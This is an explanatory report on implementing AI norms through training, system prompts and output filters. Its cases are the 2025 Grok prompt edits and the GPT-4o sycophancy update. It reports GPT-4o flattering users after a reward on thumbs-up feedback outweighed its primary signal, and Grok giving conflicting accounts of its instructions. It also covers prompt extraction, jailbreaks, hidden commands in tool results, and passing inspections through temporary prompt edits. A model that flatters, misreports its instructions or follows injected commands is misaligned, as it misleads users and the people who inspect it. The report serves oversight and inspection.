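# Trained behavior, system prompts and output filters as places to implement AI norms

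## Three places where a rule for an AI model can be put

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece by probabilities computed from the text so far. A norm is a rule about what such a system should or should not do, and it may come from a law, a contract or an agreement between states. The provider, the company that offers the model, can implement a norm in three layers of the product. It can train the model, which changes the numbers that make up the model, called weights. It can write a system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually never sees. Or it can run a filter, a separate program that reads the model's input or output and blocks, alters or reroutes it. Most filters are classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories.

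Users can seldom tell from an answer which layer produced it. The difference matters to an inspector because the layer determines what there is to inspect and how long a test result stays valid.

### One norm, implemented three times

The example in this section is the simple norm that a chatbot must not tell people which party to vote for. The Dutch data protection authority asked for roughly this in October 2025, a week before a parliamentary election. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides and found that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the share exceeded 80%. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the user's stated views matched their positions exactly, according to the Dutch outlet Security Management. The authority's vice-chair, Monique Verdier,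 called on providers to prevent the use of their systems for voting advice but did not specify how.

A provider that chose training would show the model many conversations in which someone asks for voting advice and the reply compares the parties without picking one, and would then reward the model for similar answers. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, does something close to this. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) includes the wording of several traits that Anthropic has trained into its models since early 2024. Under one of them, Claude discusses political parties, among other subjects, "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". Such training produces a trained disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way that is stored in the model's weights, so nobody has to instruct the model to behave that way during a conversation.

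A provider can put a rule in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, by adding a line such as "Do not tell users which party or candidate to vote for." This leaves the model's weights unchanged. Anthropic trains its models for neutrality and, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), reinforces it with explicit instructions in the system prompt it uses on its own website. The company acknowledges that this method is not foolproof but has found that the prompt can make a substantial difference.

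The third version lets the model answer freely. A classifier then checks the draft, estimates how likely it is to be a voting recommendation and, above some threshold, replaces it with a stock reply. The classifier will also make mistakes. It might well block a translation of a campaign leaflet, which tells people how to vote but is not the chatbot's advice. Anthropic uses classifiers around elections to detect misuse such as deceptive campaigning and voter fraud, but it relies on training and the system prompt for neutrality.

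A rule can produce the same polite refusal whether it is put in training, the system prompt or an output filter. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter, Adam Johnson, who went through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. He recalled that it had earlier declined to talk about politics at all. OpenAI might have retrained the model in between, reworded the prompt or loosened a filter, or Johnson might just have phrased his question differently. He could not tell which from the replies. Published policies do not help much, because they tend to describe what the user gets, which could be implemented in more than one layer. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) sorts the leading providers' approaches to election questions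 into four kinds (facts from a trusted source, neutral information, a redirection elsewhere, a refusal), and this is true of all four.

### The path of a request

In a deployed product, the layers act in sequence. A user types: "I rent, I earn little and I worry about the climate. Which party should I vote for?"

An input filter for the voting norm could block the question before the model processes it. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, two of its 2026 models, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. They check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Microsoft uses classification models to check both the prompt and the completed answer for the models it sells through its Azure cloud, according to its *Content filtering overview*.

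If the question passes, software joins it to the system prompt. There can be more than one system prompt, such as one from the company that developed the model and another from a business that builds a product on it. *Position is Power* (2025) describes this arrangement as a chain of prompts whose visibility differs by party. The model receives the prompts and the question as a single sequence of text, with special markers between the parts.

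Then the model generates an answer. The weights turn the sequence into probabilities for the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software picks a token, appends it and repeats. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its account of model behavior that the software often picks at random among the likely candidates. The same question can therefore receive different answers. Both the trained disposition and the system prompt act at this step by making some continuations more probable than others, so neither strictly blocks an output.

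A rule can be put in an output filter, which may read the finished answer or cut in while the answer is still appearing. Anthropic distinguishes blocks that come before any output from blocks midstream. Developers can choose whether the product then shows an error, gives a stock reply or sends the request to another model. When a cyber classifier flags a request to Opus 5, Anthropic's own apps by default re-run it on the older Opus 4.8, tell the user so and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Customers who connect through the programming interface (API) don't get this switch unless they configure it. Rerouting can make testing difficult even with notices. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers of another Anthropic model could not readily tell whether it or a weaker one had answered.

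Anthropic reroutes requests on cybersecurity, biology and the development of AI models, but not politics. If a provider did reroute the voting question, a different model would answer it, and that model might have had less training in neutrality, or none.

### How training creates a disposition

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The resulting model is fluent but, according to CSET, still struggles to refuse harmful requests. Given the voting question, it would tend to produce whatever usually follows such questions, which on the internet is often a recommendation.

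Post-training reshapes the model's behavior. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply example answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes its own answers, a grader (a person, another model or a simple program) scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's character training uses reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning over fixed examples is that it works on the answers the model actually gives, including bad ones.

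The model learns to meet the grader's standard, and it can meet a crude standard with a shortcut. A model that refuses to discuss politics at all would score perfectly on "never recommends a party" but would be useless to a voter who wants to compare tax plans. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training process can cover every situation in real use, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. For example, a model that has learned to decline when asked outright which party to vote for might still fill in a table that scores each party against the user's opinions and puts the winner at the top. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that researchers who tested chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections found some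 that supplied lists of candidates to vote for.

Training can also teach a model to follow a norm without the prompt that first stated it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to ignore commands hidden in text it had to process. They wrote a system message telling a model to treat such commands as data, collected its answers, discarded the failures, and trained on the rest with the message removed. A provider could do the same with the line about voting.

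### Why the prompt depends on the weights

A system prompt is only text, and a language model has no built-in reason to give one piece of text more authority than another. Wallace and colleagues set out to solve this problem. They argued that models of the time often gave an application developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers, so a user could cancel a rule by typing that it no longer applied.

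Their remedy was to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow a ranking of instruction sources, called the instruction hierarchy. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to break through safety training) rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests.

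Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's later version formally. The order is system, developer, user, tool, where "tool" covers material such as search results. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, counting down from the top. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one answer lies in both sets;
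- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does.

For the voting norm, the system prompt restricts the permitted answers to those that recommend no party. If a user asks for a reply in Spanish, the permitted answers narrow to neutral ones in Spanish. If a user demands the name of a party, the demand has no effect because no permitted answer satisfies it. Read literally, the formula would also discard the request for Spanish if both requests came in the same message, since it treats each source's instructions as one block. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) sets a more precise standard, under which a model should reject the conflicting part of a message and still help with the rest.

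To train for this ranking, Guo and colleagues had a second model write messages meant to make the model in training break the higher-ranked instruction, and revise them after each failure. A short program then checked whether each answer had kept to the rule, and the result determined the model's reward. After training, the small model they used, GPT-5-Mini, withstood 88.2% of attacks that human testers adapted to it, up from 63.8%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. However, the model's answers won slightly fewer comparisons against an older OpenAI model, and it got no better at handling conflicts between system and developer messages. All these results are the developer's own measurements of its method.

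Models without effective training of this kind do far worse. *Control Illusion* (2025) tested six models on simple formatting constraints. They met a single constraint 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when no other instruction conflicted with it. When the user's message contradicted the system prompt, one version of Meta's Llama followed the higher-priority constraint in 16.4% of answers on average, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 40.8%. Those models are now old and the tests differ from OpenAI's, so comparing the two sets of results does not measure progress. However, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still describes cases in which a model gives the user's request more weight than the privileged instruction.

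The same sentence in a system prompt can therefore control one model's behavior almost completely and have little effect on another's. If an agreement required every provider to insert identical wording, their models would still behave differently. A filter does not depend on how well the main model follows instructions, because it works on the text the model produces.

### The layers compared

The table compares the layers on the points that matter most for checking a norm. A surface is a way people reach a model, such as an app, a website or an API, and a snapshot is one fixed version of a model.

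| | Trained disposition | System prompt | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cost to change | Usually weeks or months, with new training and new tests; going back to an older snapshot is quicker | Minutes to hours, for the price of editing a text | Hours or days for a threshold or a list; longer to retrain a classifier |
| Who can change it | The developer, and anyone else who holds the weights and can train them further | The provider on its own products; a business that builds on the model, for its own product | Whoever runs the service, whether the developer or a cloud company |
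| Who can see it | Nobody can read it off the weights; people infer it from tests | The provider; the public only after publication or a leak | The provider; users see at most a block or a notice |
| Does it cover every surface? | Yes, wherever the same snapshot runs | Only where someone adds it | Only where someone runs it, and settings can differ |
| Does it travel with a copy of the weights? | Yes, though further training can weaken it | No | No |

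A provider can fix a fault in a system prompt the same afternoon, but an insider can introduce one just as quickly. CSET attributes a period of conspiracy talk from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to sabotage of its system prompt. Providers can also change filters without a new model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company updated Fable 5's biology classifier on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and on its own developer platform, with several outside cloud platforms to follow. Until they did, customers could get different filters on the same model depending on where they had bought access.

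Rules are hard for outsiders to see in all three places. *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model's Responses*, from the French telecoms company Orange, observes that most providers keep their system prompts private, and Orange had to base its own analysis largely on a leaked collection. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat products, but a published prompt covers only the product it belongs to. The neutrality instructions in the prompt for Claude's website do not bind API customers, who may configure the model to reflect their own political views within Anthropic's usage policy.

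This was the issue in a dispute before the US midterms. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, reported that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions. Anthropic objected that part of the research had used the API, where some key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the API with the website and found similar results. That comparison was internal, and the published error rates concern accuracy, so it doesn't show whether Claude would be equally politically neutral on both.

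### A specification is not a prompt

Some developers also publish a model specification, a document stating how they intend a model to behave. Readers can easily confuse it with a system prompt, because both are written in ordinary language and may contain the same sentences. According to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026), a system prompt is an input to the model, while a specification describes intended behavior and may or may not serve as input. The European Union's code calls for its signatories to provide both.

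Adding "never recommend a party" to OpenAI's Model Spec would not by itself change any of the model's answers. Someone would still have to train the model, edit a system prompt or build an output filter. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and usually writes it up to three months ahead of what its models do. It also tests how well the models comply. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents these tests as a way to bring systems closer to the Spec. OpenAI also promises in the Spec never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Outsiders would need to see the system messages to verify this.

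### What this means for an agreement

Several states might agree that chatbots offered to their citizens must not recommend political parties, and have inspectors put a thousand questions to each product. A provider whose model readily gives voting advice could pass by adding one line to the system prompt before the inspection, then delete the line the following week. The weights and the product name would be unchanged, but the test report would no longer describe what voters receive. If the provider told no one, this would be a silent update, a change to a deployed system's behavior without public disclosure. A provider could do the same with an output filter. Doing it through training would be slower and more expensive, and would change the weights, which an inspector with access to them could detect.

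Anthropic has published some evidence of how much results can change when layers are removed. Before releasing two of its 2026 models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, it tested whether its models could run a political influence campaign with no human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half. Anthropic does not break down how much of the difference came from each layer, so an inspector cannot tell from this test which layer to worry about most.

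Comparisons between companies have a related flaw. In its 2025 test of political even-handedness, Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt, Grok 4 and Llama 4 with theirs, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with none. GPT-5 scored 89% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%. Anthropic warned that these configuration differences might affect the results, so the prompts may account for some of the gap. An agreement that ranked or licensed products on such scores would compare different combinations of layers.

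Inspectors could instead require a test of the model alone, without the provider's system prompt or filters. That would catch the provider that passed only because of a line in its system prompt. It would also fail a provider whose filter blocks every voting recommendation, even though its product complies with the norm as written.

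## Grok in 2025 and the rule changed by editing a prompt

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers people on its own website and app, and replies publicly to posts that mention @grok on Musk's social network X. In 2025 its political answers changed abruptly several times, and in three of these cases xAI blamed text that someone had added to the model's prompt. After the second incident xAI began to publish its system prompts, so outsiders could compare them with what the chatbot did.

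### The edits of February, May and July

In February 2025 someone at xAI added an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Grok had previously named both men among the leading sources of misinformation on X. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, attributed the edit to an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed it. When someone asked xAI to be open about its other controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's replies about the two men stayed softer than before the edit, and that tests in April found the same even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet suspected further training or an adjustment of output probabilities. Search results could also explain it, since Grok draws on the web and on X, where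 people were discussing the affair.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. For hours afterwards, @grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO's streaming service. CNBC reproduced the replies. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI blamed a change to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, and said whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI did not explain how an unauthorized person had access to the prompt.

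xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and track each version of them. It also promised a stricter review of edits and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

In early July xAI changed the prompt again, this time openly. Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The new instructions, which Fortune (2025) dates to July 7, told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On July 8 @grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, and xAI switched the bot off that afternoon.

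xAI's explanation, which followed within days, named a different cause. An update to the code upstream of the bot had gone live late on July 7 and stayed active for 16 hours. It appended a set of outdated instructions to the text the bot received. xAI's staff then ran ablations, experiments in which one removes parts of a system to see which of them matter, and blamed three lines. The programmer Simon Willison preserved this part of the statement on his blog (Willison (2025)). Under one line, Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led the bot to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

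xAI described the fault as independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of what changed on July 7, but it does not clear the model. Another model might have refused to praise Hitler under the same three lines.

### What the public repository showed

Publishing the prompt worked well for the edit that xAI made openly. Fortune could quote the new lines within a day or so, and Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI explained what they might do. The New York Times tested Grok as the instructions changed. According to The Decoder's summary of those tests, by July 11 Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, which the Times took as a limit on what Musk could achieve through prompts. Part of the shift may have come from changes to the model or its search tools,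 if xAI made any in the same days.

If xAI's explanation of the antisemitic posts is correct, a reader of the repository would have suspected the wrong line. The repository showed the permission to be politically incorrect, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reports that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He also describes xAI's updates to the repository as manual and suggests automating them so that every new prompt appears when it goes into use. Automation might still have missed the July fault, because the extra text came from code outside the prompt file.

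The May edit does not appear in the repository either, because xAI had already restored the old prompt when it published its prompts. When heise looked through the first published versions, it found essentially technical instructions and no sign of political influence.

Some evidence suggests that the first release was genuine. On April 27, 2025, more than two weeks before the incident, a GitHub user called phrawzty (2025) posted what appeared to be Grok 3's system prompt. Its opening closely matches the official text of May 16, as translated in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), which makes it unlikely that the prompt was invented. However, the matching text is for the chat assistant, while the May incident happened on the X bot. The official files are also templates with switches, such as those for search and memory, so the prompt the model receives depends on how xAI's software sets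 them for each user.

A version of the prompt on GitHub proves only that someone with access to the repository stored that text there, not that xAI's servers send it to the model. By xAI's own account, the servers sent different text for 16 hours in July.

Coverage is another weakness. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) listed what the repository contained:

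- the prompts for Grok 4 on its website and on X;
- the prompts for Grok 3;
- the prompt for a feature on X that explains posts;
- the prompt for the @grok bot;
- short texts that xAI puts in front of requests to Grok models through its API.

This was broader than Anthropic's disclosure, which left out the API. The institute found no such disclosure for the main systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers. But the list has no entry for Grok's personas, which are characters with their own instructions. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed those prompts. One directed the character to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. A norm against political manipulation would matter more for that character than for the default assistant.

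The repository was also last updated on November 18, 2025, according to xAI's GitHub page, while several of the company's other repositories show changes from August and September 2026. xAI has released newer models since. *System Prompts Leaks*, an unverified community collection, lists a prompt for Grok 4.2. It seems much more likely that xAI stopped publishing its prompts than that it left them all unchanged for ten months.

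### Leaked prompts as a check

Outsiders who distrust an official system prompt can compare it with a leaked one. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) makes this comparison for five Claude models, within a corpus of 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Anthropic's published versions averaged 3,080 words, and the leaked versions averaged 20,215. In four of the five pairs, between 76% and 94% of the official text's five-word sequences also appeared in the leaked file, so the published part seems to be real. Most of the additional text describes tools and their use. As a result, safety rules took up about 35% of the official prompts but only 9% of the leaked ones, according to a simple classifier that was right in 35 of 48 sample checks.

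A published prompt can therefore be accurate and still leave out most of what the model reads. Instructions for a search tool sound technical, but they could easily include a rule about which news sources to prefer.

Leaked prompts may be incomplete or invented, because people obtain them by coaxing the model to repeat its instructions or by piecing fragments together. Patsakis and colleagues found that successive leaked Claude prompts differed by about 15,000 words per version, compared with about 1,300 for the official Sonnet series. They treat the gap as a sign of unreliable leaks rather than of real edits. For 341 of their 407 files, no other collection had a near-copy that could confirm them.

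Even a single attempt to extract Grok's system prompt could give an ambiguous result. A user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, would not show its prompt. Willison first read this as a retreat from the openness that xAI had promised. He then added that the website might have failed to display the text, or that Grok might have searched the web and repeated the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4, and he concluded that outsiders could not tell which explanation was right. Grok's answers about its own instructions had also conflicted in May, when it denied to CNBC that anyone had programmed it to promote "white genocide" but told other users that it had instructions to treat the claim as real.

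### How far a system prompt binds a model

An inspector who had the complete, current prompt still could not determine from it everything the product does. In July 2025, for example, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering questions about contentious subjects such as immigration, although, as The Decoder points out, its official prompt contained no instruction to do so. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. The behavior apparently arose in the model and its tools, but xAI tried to suppress it by editing the prompt. Willison (2025) found a new line in the repository that required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis".

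Researchers disagree about how well system prompt instructions work. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) sorted the claims about system-level instructions in 287 papers from 2022 to 2025, selected from 923 records. Some papers report that explicit values reduce unsafe answers, and others that models stay unsafe despite explicit safety rules. Some recommend long and specific prompts, others short ones. The review warns of a "compliance illusion", in which a prompt appears to satisfy a norm but the model's behavior does not. Because it collects claims and does not pool measurements, the review can't be used to estimate how large a prompt's effect usually is. Many of the models in those papers are now out of date.

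McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, report newer results in *IH-Benchmark*. They ran 32 model configurations five times each through 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with a rule in the system prompt. On average, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time. The older models in *Control Illusion* did far worse, though on different tests.

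The wording of the rule made a large difference. Each rule had a plain version, a second version that added clauses against attempts to get around it, and a third that also prescribed the exact refusal. The table shows how often models passed when a user directly asked them to break the rule.

| Model | Plain rule | With clauses against override | With a prescribed refusal as well |
|---|---|---|---|
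| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.4% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Mean of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

To pass in the last column, a model also had to give the prescribed refusal, so the lower scores there do not necessarily mean that models broke the rule more often. DeepSeek V3.1 may have followed the rule but worded its refusals differently. The first two columns are easier to interpret. Adding a few clauses more than doubled Qwen's compliance but had no effect on Grok's. Testing a mandatory sentence on one company's model would therefore reveal little about its effect on other companies' models.

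Compliance also varied with the kind of rule. Models followed limits on topics and stances 93.8% of the time, which is encouraging for a norm such as not recommending a political party, but they followed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. However, each test consisted of a single user message, and people who want a forbidden answer often keep trying.

Conflicting instructions can also arrive in material that the model looks up. McCauley and colleagues hid commands in emails, web pages and other tool results, and average compliance with the higher-ranked instruction fell to 69.6%. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against conflicting users but 61.2% against these hidden commands. It scored 31.0% when the system prompt had no warning about such material, 63.7% with a short warning and 88.9% with a detailed one. Because Grok reads strangers' posts, it is exposed to this kind of text, and deleting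 a few cautionary lines from its prompt could make it much more likely to follow hidden commands.

Further studies suggest that a good score in one setting may not carry over to another. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) compared five models that accept images. In text-only tests, newer models consistently followed instructions better, but this pattern broke down when users combined images with requests that contradicted the system message. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks in which models followed instructions less well as the text grew longer and the instructions more complex. Leaked prompts have run to 20,000 words, so a rule that works in a one-line test prompt might be less effective in the product. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reports that models also lose track of their system prompts in long conversations.

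Where text is placed also changes its effect. In *Position is Power*, Anna Neumann and her co-authors gave six commercial models the same fact about the user, such as a religion or a disability, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They covered 50 demographic groups and asked the models to describe groups and to rank them in 40 scenarios about allocating resources. They found more bias in all six models' descriptions when the fact was in the system prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. An outsider who copies a published system prompt into the chat box is therefore not reproducing the product.

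### Inspecting the prompt layer

The simplest method is for the provider to disclose the prompt. Readers can then spot an instruction that openly breaks a norm, such as the February line about Musk and Trump, which would have violated a norm of political neutrality. Disclosure fails if the text is incomplete, out of date or different from what the servers send. It also doesn't reveal behavior that the prompt did not cause, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk's views. Later sections cover the European Union's requirement to disclose prompts.

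A version history shows what changed and when, so people can match an edit to a change in behavior. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) ask for such histories to include the reasons for each change, the settings in which it applies and the people who approved it. xAI's public history contains none of the text that the company blamed for the May incident or the antisemitic posts. An internal history that recorded every change automatically would probably have included the May edit. Capturing the July fault would also have required a history of the surrounding code.

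Access logs record which account opened or edited a file, and when. In May, they could have shown how someone got in, a detail heise found missing from xAI's statement. They don't show whether an edit was a good idea, and a shared or stolen account can hide the person using it. xAI also keeps the logs itself, so an inspector would want copies stored where its staff cannot alter them.

Approval records would have exposed the February and May edits, since xAI says neither went through proper review. Such records offer much less protection against a change that management wants. xAI published the July line on political incorrectness under its own name, and the change may well have been properly approved. If neutrality had been a binding norm, the July edit would have been more serious than the other two, because a better review process would not have stopped it.

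The remaining way to separate the prompt's effects from those of the weights is to run the same questions with and without the prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched Claude models for unwanted habits that training had produced by accident, first without and then with Anthropic's published system prompts. The prompts greatly reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. The same comparison can test individual lines of a prompt, as xAI's own ablations did.

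Detecting ideological steering from a model's answers needs careful controls, because answers also vary by chance. *Don't Change My View* (2025) compares answers under pairs of system prompts, and in a quarter of the pairs the two prompts are identical, so any difference the method reports there is a false positive. The study also used Grok 4's real prompt.

Outsiders may not be able to test Grok without a system prompt, because xAI puts its own text in front of API requests even when the customer leaves the system prompt empty. Only xAI, or an inspector with access to its servers, can test the model without that text.

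The choice of questions also limits these tests. Almost any question could have revealed the May edit, but a test set would have missed the February edit unless it included questions about Musk, Trump and misinformation. The July instructions caused harm by amplifying what was already in a thread, so isolated, polite questions might have revealed nothing unusual. Testers would need to include hostile threads, long conversations and search results, and to repeat the tests after each edit.

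Inspectors could also ask for the complete text that the model received for a random sample of real requests, with users' private details removed. A sample from July 8 would have contained the three lines missing from the public repository. Inspectors would still have to trust the provider to draw the sample honestly, unless someone else controlled the recording of requests.

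## GPT-4o in April 2025 and the written rule that training undid

The Grok incidents came mainly from text added to a prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI had a similar public failure that came from the model's weights. An update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT, made it flatter users and agree with almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and OpenAI had already published a rule against it.

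### The rule and the update

The April 11 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under this rule, the facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing, and the assistant should give constructive feedback when users ask for an opinion on their work. One example is a haiku about a late-night McDonald's meal in a hotel room. A compliant reply may praise the poem but also mentions that it does not follow the 5-7-5 pattern, while a reply that only praises it violates the rule. The Decoder had quoted the same rule from the February version, so the rule was roughly ten weeks old when the GPT-4o update came out.

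OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Willison (2025) preserved a reply in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement as a gag gift "genius" and praised the user's instinct for production and marketing. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

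### How a new reward weakened an old one

OpenAI published a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. It explains that each major update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT involved new post-training. Staff tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in one model. In the reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI scored each answer with several reward signals, for criteria such as correctness, safety, compliance with the Model Spec and whether users liked the answer, and chose how much each signal counted.

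The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified version with two signals shows how this can happen. Let P be an answer's score on the primary signal, U its score on user feedback, and w the weight of the primary signal. The total reward is then:

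R = w·P + (1 − w)·U

Suppose a user presents a weak business plan. An honest critique scores P = 0.8 and U = 0.4, and a flattering reply scores P = 0.5 and U = 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its own.) With w = 0.8, the critique earns 0.72 and the flattery 0.58, so training makes critiques more likely. With w = 0.5, the critique earns 0.60 and the flattery 0.70, so training makes flattery more likely. The order reverses once w falls below 0.625, even though the primary signal still scores the critique higher.

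OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed the use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight it had. The Model Spec does not contain this information either, so someone who had read all of it in April could not have predicted what the training would reward.

### Why the tests let it through

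OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's, the users who got it seemed to like it.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The A/B tests could not make up for this because they relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a test that counts them.

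Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said in its post-mortem that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, but a team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic. The testers' written comments would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published them.

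### The two repairs

OpenAI watched the first reactions over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous weights on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep ChatGPT stable. On April 29, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the earlier version again and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

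| Period in 2025 | Weights | System prompt | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Earlier version | Earlier text (probably) | More balanced |
| April 24 to 27 | Updated version | Earlier text | Marked flattery |
| Late April 27 until the rollback | Updated version | Revised text | Less flattery |
| After the rollback of April 28 and 29 | Earlier version | Revised text | More balanced |

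Within a week, ChatGPT had run on four combinations of weights and prompt, all under the name GPT-4o. An inspector's report dated April 23 would have been out of date two days later. The update was also close to a silent one. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little about the changes.

The public knows the wording of the prompt edit only through a leak. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the change. The old prompt instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

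For a few days, the old line in the system prompt looked like the cause. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects and then found an antidote. Willison (2025) first presented the line as the cause, then added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed it was not and that other observers had reported the line was much older than the update. If those observers are right, the earlier weights had run with the same line without producing this much flattery. People who compared only the two leaked prompts would have wrongly blamed the system prompt.

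The prompt edit was quick but only a partial fix. OpenAI said it reduced much of the harm but still went ahead with the rollback, and published no measurement of either step's effect. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that prompting alone cannot easily undo sycophancy once a company has trained it into a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than changes in post-training.

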